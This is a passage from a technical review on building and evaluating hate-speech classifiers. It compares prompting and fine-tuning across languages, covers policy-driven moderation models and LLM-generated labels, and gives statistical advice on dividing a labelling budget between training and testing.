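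Using labels worked much better. Before applying the second correction, Iqbal and colleagues used the 1,921 labelled development posts to rescale the model's confidence and adjust each class up or down, and the error fell to 0.071. This rescaling requires estimating only a handful of numbers, so a few hundred labels might be enough, but they didn't test that.

Language models often, but not always, overuse the harmful label. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe a 2025 study in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two older instruction-following models, labelled too few posts abusive, while Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, both tuned with human feedback, labelled too many. The direction of the error stayed the same across datasets and prompts, so a team can estimate it from a small labelled sample.

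### Prompting and fine-tuning in other languages

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, compared prompting with fine-tuning in eight languages. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-101 and BloomZ-7B1, and fine-tuned two smaller multilingual models, XLM-T and mDeBERTa. The table gives the best macro F1 for each approach. HateCheck here refers to each language's version of the test suite.

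| Language | Dataset, fine-tuned | Dataset, prompted | HateCheck, fine-tuned | HateCheck, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 70.6 | 25.5 | 71.9 |
| French | 51.6 | 55.6 | 26.6 | 84.6 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 84.2 |
| German | 80.4 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 89.7 |
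| Turkish | 92.7 | 81.8 | not tested | not tested |

On posts from the same source as the training data, fine-tuning scored 3 to 14 points higher than prompting in five languages and slightly lower in the other three. On HateCheck, prompting scored higher in every language, often by a very large margin. The fine-tuned classifiers with scores around 25 flagged almost nothing, much like the Hindi and Arabic models that Röttger and colleagues trained on the same two datasets.

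The fine-tuned German classifier did best on HateCheck. Its training set is adversarial, like the English posts that worked best for Röttger and colleagues, which were written to fool classifiers.

For three languages in which prompting did worse than fine-tuning, Ghorbanpour and colleagues also fine-tuned on smaller samples. Fine-tuning overtook prompting after about 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. Those Hindi samples included only about 37 to 49 hateful posts.

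These comparisons somewhat favour prompting, because each prompted score is the best result from several models and many prompts, apparently chosen by test score. A team with a new dataset would need labelled posts to find the best prompt, and the best prompt differed between languages.

Maggini and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning generally did better than prompting Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B across ten datasets in five languages. But seven of these cover fake news, political bias or hyperpartisan reporting. The other three contain tweets about Covid-19, in which "harmful" mostly refers to possible misinformation, so the study provides little evidence about hate speech.

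Its metric, weighted F1, also barely reflects performance on the harmful class, because it weights each class by size and only 3% of the Bulgarian test tweets are harmful. A classifier that never flags anything would score about 0.95. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.966 and the best prompted one about 0.86, so the prompted model scored lower mainly because it flagged harmless tweets. It could still have found more of the harmful tweets than the fine-tuned model did.

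### Adding examples

Labelled examples in a prompt can show the model which answer format to use and how to separate harmful content from acceptable content. They can also mislead it, because a set of five examples may all involve the same topic or make harmful posts seem more common than they are.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues used one to five examples per prompt, taken from each dataset's training set. Llama's best prompt with examples beat its best prompt without them on seven of the eight datasets, and Qwen's did on four. Most of the changes were between −4 and +6 points, but in German the two models gained 25 and 27. Llama's best German prompt contained only one example, which can hardly show a community's standards. The example may have corrected something simpler, such as a tendency to give nearly every post the same answer.

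Adding more examples does not reliably improve performance. Maggini and colleagues tested between one and ten, and performance often peaked at an intermediate number. On one set of news articles, Llama's F1 fell from 0.751 with one example to 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. Examples can also hurt weak models. In the Tigrinya benchmark, the smaller open models did worse with examples than without.

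The order of the examples matters too, because the model processes the prompt as a sequence and an example's influence can depend on its position. Six examples can appear in 720 different orders, and there are nearly 65 million ways to choose four examples from 200 labelled posts. Testing many orders or selections and keeping the best requires a labelled development set, which reintroduces the problem Perez and colleagues identified in few-shot research.

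Maggini and colleagues tested whether choosing diverse examples for the prompt works better than choosing them at random. They embedded the candidate examples and used a method that favours sets of examples that differ from each other. The diverse sets sometimes gave steadier results, but neither approach was consistently better.

A safer approach is to fix a balanced set of examples in advance and average the model's probabilities over several orderings of the examples, although each ordering requires another call to the model. With 100 or more labelled posts, training an adapter is likely to make better use of them, because a prompt usually has room for only some of the posts and their effect depends on how the user arranges them.

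A model can give different answers to an unchanged prompt. Iqbal and colleagues sent the same 500 HateXplain posts to Jev four times. Jev classified 96.4% of them the same way in all four runs, but the probability it gave one option differed by up to 29 percentage points between runs.

### Stating the line in words

Short definitions in the prompt have had little success, although they should help if the model lacks only the dataset's standard. Ghorbanpour and colleagues tried one kind of prompt that defined hate speech and another that distinguished it from related kinds of abuse. When Llama and Qwen were given no examples, the definition was not the best prompt for any of the eight datasets, and the distinction was best for only one dataset per model. Both kinds of prompt were more useful for Aya-101, an older model.

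Human annotators responded similarly in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, where only detailed guidelines improved agreement. People and current language models learn almost nothing new from a one-sentence definition about attacks on protected groups. They need rules for labelling reclaimed slurs, quotations and insults to politicians.

Longer instructions have worked better. Maggini and colleagues worked with a political scientist to write codebooks, which combine a definition with detailed criteria and examples of how to apply them. The codebooks improved results on the Covid-19 tweets for every combination of model and language except Qwen in Arabic. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy from a short description of the subject. Two small language models classified content better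 with these policies than with a definition alone or with examples. In several areas, the drafts were competitive with policies written by experts.

A drafted policy makes the standard explicit, but that standard may not be the community's, so somebody still has to read the policy and correct the rules that don't fit.

### Ten questions instead of one

xList-Hate splits the definition into parts and leaves the combination to a separate step:

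1. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, each in a separate call. They cover a protected target, hostile content, slurs, dehumanisation, scapegoating, calls for exclusion, threats, incitement to violence, whether the writer endorses the message, and whether the targeted group would probably feel attacked.
2. Each prompt includes a short explanation of the question and a few examples, but never mentions the final label.
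3. The ten answers form a list of ones and zeros, with 1,024 possible combinations.
4. A decision tree, which is a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, turns the list into a verdict.

The tree can therefore adapt to a dataset's standard. If annotators ignored slurs unless the writer also attacked someone, the tree can learn that rule in a form people can read.

Girón and colleagues compared this tree-based method with asking models directly whether a post is hate speech. The trees were always trained on other datasets. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the method improved AUC in all but one of 35 comparisons, by as much as 0.197. The exception was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on posts from Stormfront.

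Whether the checklist outperforms fine-tuning depends on the training data. When the trees and the fine-tuned models were both trained on HateXplain, the checklist did better on other datasets for five of the eight language models. When both were trained on the much larger and broader Measuring Hate Speech corpus, fine-tuning did better for all eight. Some of the fine-tuned baselines also look faulty. A fine-tuned DeBERTa had an AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain's own test set, far worse than guessing.

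The checklist needs labels to train its tree, so it is not a zero-shot method. A tree with ten binary inputs should need far fewer labels than a fine-tuned model, but Girón and colleagues trained theirs on full datasets. Making ten calls per post is also slow, and Mistral Small took 1.2 seconds per post on a single graphics card.

### Models that take a policy as input

Several recent models are built to apply whatever policy the user supplies. *SingGuard* (2026) defines a policy as a list of rules, P = {r1, …, rn}. The model has to judge the content against those rules and name the categories that apply. Users can change the task by changing the policy, without retraining the model.

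OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model with versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, classifies content using a policy given in the prompt. In *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such policies, the model receives the policy in a developer message and the content in a separate user message. This separation should make the model less likely to treat text in a post as an instruction.

*Shieldstral* (2026) presents a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. Its developers turned about 54 million training samples, labelled with different sets of categories, into yes-or-no questions so that one model could learn from all of them. The user writes a criterion in ordinary language, and the model returns a score for how well the post fits it. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' own test of fine-grained categories.

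*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied such models to the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral received the full policy ten times, each time with a question about a different kind of harm. A post counted as safe if all ten scores were below 0.5. Otherwise, it got the label with the highest score. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, needed a workaround because Meta had trained it on a fixed list of harms. Users can replace the list in its prompt, but a model trained on one set of rules may not fully adopt another.

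A good score on such a test shows that a model can follow clearly written rules, but much of HateXplain's standard exists only in its annotators' votes. Even the full guidelines would not reproduce those votes, since annotators given the same definitions and examples still often disagreed. A policy model would also miss unwritten habits, like the loose use of "Incitement to Violence" that Šuppa and Kopčan found, unless someone noticed them and wrote them down.

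### What a stronger model changes

The direct-question results in xList-Hate include models of very different sizes, tested on both HateCheck and HateXplain.

| Model | AUC on HateCheck | AUC on HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.718 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.783 | 0.621 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.812 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.843 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.868 | 0.605 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.835 | 0.621 |
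| Mistral Small 24B | 0.877 | 0.625 |

Larger models did steadily better on HateCheck, where the cases are clear and follow a published definition. On HateXplain, scores hardly changed above 3 billion parameters. A more capable model is better at handling negation and recognising quotations, but this doesn't help it predict where a group of crowdworkers drew the line between offensive and hateful.

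The high HateCheck scores in Wang and Song's tests show that models of late 2026 have continued the first trend. Jev's score of 0.514 on HateXplain suggests that the second limit remains, although Iqbal and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which might do better.

Large language models' weakness in less common languages will probably shrink as models improve. On Tigrinya comments, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, had an F1 of 71% without examples, 15 points below a small model fine-tuned on Tigrinya. Newer models may well have closed part of that gap. Better models can't make up for missing context, though, because no model can recover a conversation that isn't in its input. Adding the title and description of the video under which a comment appeared raised GPT-4o's score by 3.7 points and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, by 12.8.

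Comparing the errors of several strong models is a simple way to find out what limits performance on a new dataset. Mistakes that only the weaker models make probably come from a lack of ability. If none of the models' answers match the label, the cause is more likely to be a wrong label, missing context or an unstated rule. For example, the errors that Wang and Song's four models shared on HateCheck were mostly about who counts as a target of hate speech.

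## Dividing a labelling budget between training and testing

A team that prompts a model needs some labelled posts to test it, and a team that trains its own classifier needs more for training. With a fixed budget, the second team can use each annotator's judgement on a new training post, a training post that already has a label, or a test post.

### One vote per training post or three

Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 votes on training posts, and each vote has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The team could label 1,000 posts once, or label 333 posts three times and take the majority, which cuts the error rate to 10.4% (0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8). As a rule of thumb, a label with error rate *e* is worth (1 − 2*e*)² clean labels, so the 1,000 single labels are worth 360 clean ones and the 333 majority labels only 209.

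Under this rule, collecting one vote per item is a better use of the budget than taking the majority of three at every error rate below 50%, because the majority makes a label worth at most 2.25 times as much but costs three times as much.

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used real annotators' votes to compare labelling more examples once with labelling fewer examples several times, on a budget of 12,000 votes. On offensive language, 12,000 posts with one vote each gave an average score of 81.5 across three models, and 4,000 posts with three votes each gave 80.4. Single votes gave higher scores for every model on all four tasks. Cleaner labels for all 12,000 posts, which would have cost at least three times as much, raised the offensive language score only to 82.0. Learning curves are usually steeper with fewer posts, so the advantage of single votes may be larger in a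 small dataset.

### When a second opinion pays

Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, found cases where extra votes on existing examples help more than single votes on new ones. They trained decision trees on eight datasets, none about harmful content, and added artificial errors to the labels. On the mushroom dataset, extra votes helped more when votes were right only 60% of the time and there were 100 existing examples. New examples helped more when votes were right 80% of the time and there were 50 existing examples. The first result goes against the rule of thumb, probably because the rule assumes a learner that doesn't memorise wrong labels, and decision trees can.

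Repeated votes are also worth buying when posts are expensive. If obtaining a post costs ρ times as much as a vote, a post with *k* votes costs ρ + k. At a 20% error rate, a label from three votes is worth 1.74 times as much as a label from one, so collecting three votes is better once ρ is above about 1.7. Tweets from a keyword search cost almost nothing, but a group chat between teenagers requires everyone's consent and could easily cost more than several votes.

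Rare classes are a third case, but only some of the posts need more votes. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts with a 5% base rate and 5% errors, only half of the 950 posts labelled harmful were actually harmful. Collecting two more votes on each of those 950 posts raises that share to 91%, for a total of 11,900 votes. Collecting three votes on every post would take 30,000 votes and raise the share to 88%, but it would identify 496 of the 500 harmful posts instead of 474.

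Ipeirotis and colleagues found that relabelling only the posts with split votes wastes votes, because a truly ambiguous post stays split however many people label it. This approach also misses errors, since a post with three identical wrong votes is never relabelled. They instead estimate the probability that the majority is wrong, assuming at first that any vote share is equally likely. It is 31% for a vote of 2–1, 6% for 3–0 and about 2% for 60–40. The 60–40 post therefore needs no more votes, although people disagree about it far more than about the 3–0 post.

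Chen and colleagues tried using a classifier to choose which posts to relabel. They labelled 10,000 posts once, trained a model on them, and bought two more votes for each of the 1,000 posts whose labels the model fitted worst. On offensive language, this method scored 81.6, practically the same as labelling 12,000 posts once each.

### Choosing posts with active learning

Active learning tries to spend each vote where it will improve the classifier most. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated it with Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and with Founta and colleagues' tweets, hiding each label until the procedure asked for it:

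1. Start with a pool of 20,000 unlabelled posts, use keywords to select 20 of them, and label these.
2. Train a classifier on the labelled posts.
3. Run it on the rest of the pool and select the 50 posts it is least sure about, which for two classes are those with probabilities closest to 50%.
4. Label these 50, add them to the training set and train a new classifier from scratch.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

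When 5% of the Wikipedia comments were attacks, a small BERT-style model needed 220 labels, chosen by a selection procedure, to reach 90% of the macro F1 it got from all 20,000. Random selection needed at least 100 more. With up to 2,000 selected comments, the model scored higher (0.855) than with the full pool (0.807). The procedure had picked attacks much more often than chance would, so the training set was close to balanced. The 0.855 is slightly inflated because it is the best test-set score from many rounds. When half the comments were attacks, training on 2,000 selected comments only matched the full pool.

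Hakimi and colleagues found little benefit from active learning on German TikTok comments. A language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration, and about 22% of the rest were anti-immigrant. They tested four selection strategies with up to 530 labels, and none reliably outperformed random sampling. The most consistent strategy, which selects uncertain comments, scored 0.2 to 2.6 points of macro F1 higher than random sampling when people supplied the labels. Active learning seems to help most when harmful posts are rare in the pool.

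The resulting sample is skewed towards the posts one classifier was least certain about, so it can't be used to estimate the base rate and makes a poor test set. It can also miss whole kinds of abuse. If the first 20 posts contain only slurs, the classifier may give a coded insult a 2% probability of being harmful, and similar posts may not be selected in any round. Adding some random posts to each batch gives these insults a chance of selection, though a small one if they are rare. Kirk and colleagues also warn that both of their datasets contain mostly explicit abuse, and that uncertain posts may take longer to label and be more distressing to read.

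### Buying labels from a language model

Hakimi and colleagues also compared human annotators with two language models, GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, and Qwen3.5, an open model they ran on their own hardware. They trained four small language models on labels from each source and tested all of them against crowdworkers' majority votes. The table gives macro F1.

| Training labels | Cost of labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | XLM-R |
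|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from crowdworkers | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | own hardware | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2 was about as good a source of training labels as the crowdworkers. With all its labels, it was better for three of the four models, at less than a tenth of the cost. But each human training label was a single crowdworker's vote, so trained annotators might have done better. The team still needed people to label the 1,200 comments used for development and testing.

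GPT-5.2 did well when it answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers, one about topic and one about hostility. When a single question covered both, it labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant. With two questions, the share fell to 34%, almost exactly the same as the crowdworkers'.

Some systematic error remained even with better questions. In every version of the task, both models flagged 45 to 63 percentage points more of the comments about border control than the crowdworkers did. A classifier trained on such labels learns the same error, however many labels there are. There were so few of these comments that they barely affected the overall scores, so a team would find the problem only by comparing human and machine labels topic by topic.

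A majority vote among several language models removes errors that only one of them makes. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which three models voted on 48,330 examples of media bias, and classifiers trained on the resulting labels matched those trained on human labels. But voting can't correct an error that all the models share, such as the one GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both made on border control.

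Machine labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. The share was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. If a platform sends moderators only the posts classified with low confidence, more of these errors will escape review.

### A few good labels or many cheap ones

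A team can also combine cheap and expensive labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B first on cheap, unreliable labels and then on correct ones. They assumed that a correct label costs one unit and a cheap one a tenth as much. With a budget of 64 units or less, cheap labels alone worked best. With 256 or 512 units, a mixture was best, and well above 1,000 units the whole budget should go to correct labels. At about 257 units, the best mixture had roughly nine cheap labels for each correct one, which splits the budget almost equally between the two kinds.

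The tasks were mostly reading comprehension and common-sense questions with balanced classes, so these thresholds don't carry over to hate speech. The cheap labels also came from a small model trained on 8,000 correct labels, whose cost the budgets leave out. The general pattern is more useful than the thresholds. A model can learn the basics of a task from cheap labels, but after a while more of them stop helping, and a correct label is then worth its higher price. Larger models seemed to reach that point sooner.

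Google's experiment with advertising content is a more extreme case. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a form of active learning for problems such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of ads:

1. A prompted language model labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless.
2. An algorithm groups similar ads within each class and looks for places where a clickbait group overlaps a harmless one.
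3. Within each overlap, it finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels, and sends these to experts.
4. Half of the process is then training and half is measurement: some expert labels fine-tune the model and the others test it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

They compared this with fine-tuning on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The expert-labelled training sets contained about 400 ads for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The table gives Cohen's kappa.

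| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Larger model (3.25 billion weights), crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Smaller model (1.8 billion weights), crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved a lot, while the smaller one merely did as well with far fewer labels. The reduction in labels was impressive, at a factor of 250 to 400, but the 10,000 in the title refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

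The experiment also can't show what caused the improvement, because the two training sets differed in who labelled them, how the ads were chosen and how many were positive (about 40% compared with 5%). The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert-labelled training ads, which probably favoured the models trained on them. Krause and Chang report that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced ones reliably, a level that few hate speech datasets come close to.

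### Generated training examples

Language models can write training material as well as label it. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) uses a model's own explanations to create more training examples from each labelled post. For a HateXplain post labelled "offensive", the model writes separate explanations of why the post is offensive, why it is hateful and why it is normal. The method then pairs the first explanation with each of the other two and trains the model to be more likely to produce the one for the correct label. With three classes, 100 labelled posts produce 200 pairs.

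Training on 256 posts per class, 768 in total, raised Llama-3.1-8B's macro F1 on HateXplain from 0.58 to 0.64. The same model scored 0.72 when trained on the whole dataset, and GPT-5-chat scored 0.62 with 16 examples in the prompt. However, the Llama model had already been trained on HateCOT, a large collection of toxic posts with labels and explanations. Without HateCOT, it scored 0.52.

The method adds no new information about where annotators draw the line, and it repeats each of their mistakes in two training pairs. If a hateful post is labelled "offensive", both pairs train the model to prefer "offensive", and one of them trains it to reject "hateful".

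Generating whole posts adds variety and avoids the privacy problem of using real bullying. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) describes SynBullying, a collection of conversations in which several language models play different roles. It also notes mixed findings on whether generated data can match real data for training. A model's imitation of how children insult each other may be out of date or too polite, and Kath and colleagues warn that such text can amplify the model's biases. Testing therefore still requires real posts.

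### How many test posts are enough

A small test set gives imprecise scores. If a classifier finds 40 of 50 harmful test posts, its recall is 0.80, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.057, and a 95% interval from about 0.69 to 0.91. Narrowing the interval to ±5 percentage points requires about 250 harmful posts. If 5% of posts are harmful, finding that many means labelling about 5,000 random posts.

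Comparisons between classifiers are also unreliable, even on the same posts. Suppose a second classifier finds 43 of the 50, including five that the first missed, but misses two that the first found. If the two were equally good, the seven posts on which they differ would still split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time.

Once a training set is reasonably large, additional labels are often more useful in the test set. Röttger and colleagues' Spanish model gained only one point of macro F1 when its training set grew from 1,000 posts to 2,000. If 10% of posts are harmful, moving 1,000 posts from training to a test set of 500 would increase the number of harmful test posts from 50 to 150. The confidence interval around a recall of 0.80 would then shrink from 11 points either side to about 6.

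### Wrong labels in the test set

If 10% of test labels are wrong at random, a perfect classifier has a measured accuracy of 90%. A label error rate of e multiplies the accuracy gap between two classifiers by 1 − 2e, the same factor as in training. Here that factor is 0.8, so true accuracies of 90% and 80% are measured as 82% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

Errors in test labels distort a class's scores much more when the class is rare. In a test set of 10,000 posts, 500 of them harmful, a 10% random error rate would leave 450 harmful posts correctly labelled and label 950 harmless ones as harmful. A perfect classifier would then have a measured recall of 450 / 1,400, or 32%. Rechecking every test post labelled "harmful" would remove most of this distortion. Rechecking only the posts where a classifier disagrees with the label would bias the test in that classifier's favour,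 because the wrong labels it agrees with would go uncorrected.

Machine labels can make testing cheaper if people measure how often the labels are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats a language model's judgements as noisy labels, uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the model is right on positive and negative cases, and includes these rates in the statistical test. Suppose a model flags 90% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 14% of a large sample, the true share of harmful posts is about (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6%. Without such a correction, a classifier trained and tested on the same model's labels would be marked correct when it repeated that model's mistakes.

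### One vote per test post or more than ten

Two recent papers seem to give opposite advice about how many votes to collect for each post in a test set. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for a large enough budget, a single vote per post gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) concludes that reliable comparisons often need more than ten votes per post.

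Dorner and Hardt's argument resembles the one for training. If each vote is right with probability *q* and one classifier is more accurate than another by *ε*, its expected lead on the test set is (2q − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three votes per post increases this lead by a factor of at most 1.5. But the same number of votes then covers a third as many posts, which increases random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. For example, suppose votes are right 80% of the time and two classifiers with accuracies of 85% and 80% make independent mistakes. The better classifier comes out ahead about 98% of the time on 1,500 posts with one vote each, and about 95% of the time on 500 posts with three votes each.

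The theorem assumes two classes, posts that are cheap to obtain, and annotator votes that are more likely to be right than wrong on every post. Its conclusion can fail if the worse classifier shares the annotators' mistakes, for instance because it was trained on labels from the same people. The theorem also applies only to ranking classifiers by accuracy, so there is more reason to buy cleaner labels when measuring a classifier's exact accuracy or its recall on a rare class.

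Pandita and colleagues simulated votes based on real datasets. In each simulation, one model answered exactly as the annotators would, and the other's answers were 30% noise. They looked for the smallest budget needed to reliably tell the two models apart, using several metrics. Accuracy compares only the most common answers, while total variation adds up the differences between the annotators' and the model's shares for every answer. If 90% of annotators and 60% of a model's answers label a post toxic, the model is correct under accuracy, but total variation is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|, or 0.6.

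| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy: total votes (per post) | Total variation: total votes (per post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments, 17,280 annotators | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations, 123 annotators | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 4,554 texts rated for offensiveness, 4,309 annotators from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, 5-class question | 2,000 tweets about work, 5 annotators each | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
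| Jobs, 12-class question | the same tweets | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two votes per post were best on all three datasets about harmful content, as Dorner and Hardt would predict. The advice to collect more than ten votes applies to metrics that measure the spread of opinion, which a single vote can't show. The only dataset where accuracy also needed many votes had 12 classes, and Dorner and Hardt's theorem covers only two-class problems. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, likewise recommend more posts for matching the majority and more annotators for capturing the range of opinion.

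The budget of about 1,000 votes is encouraging, but on the Toxicity dataset, at 120 votes per post, it covers only eight comments. Eight comments can't represent threats, slurs, sarcasm and insults against several groups, and the simulation doesn't account for this because it models votes, not the content of posts. The best number of votes per post also depends on the statistical method. For total variation, confidence intervals on the three harmful-content datasets were narrowest with five to seven votes per post, whereas significance tests worked best with 80 to 140. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common metrics. Pandita and colleagues have not yet checked their results by collecting new votes.

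Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several votes per post on a small sample at the start of a project, to find out where the instructions are unclear. Once the instructions and the annotators are settled, the rest of the test budget can go to single votes on new posts.
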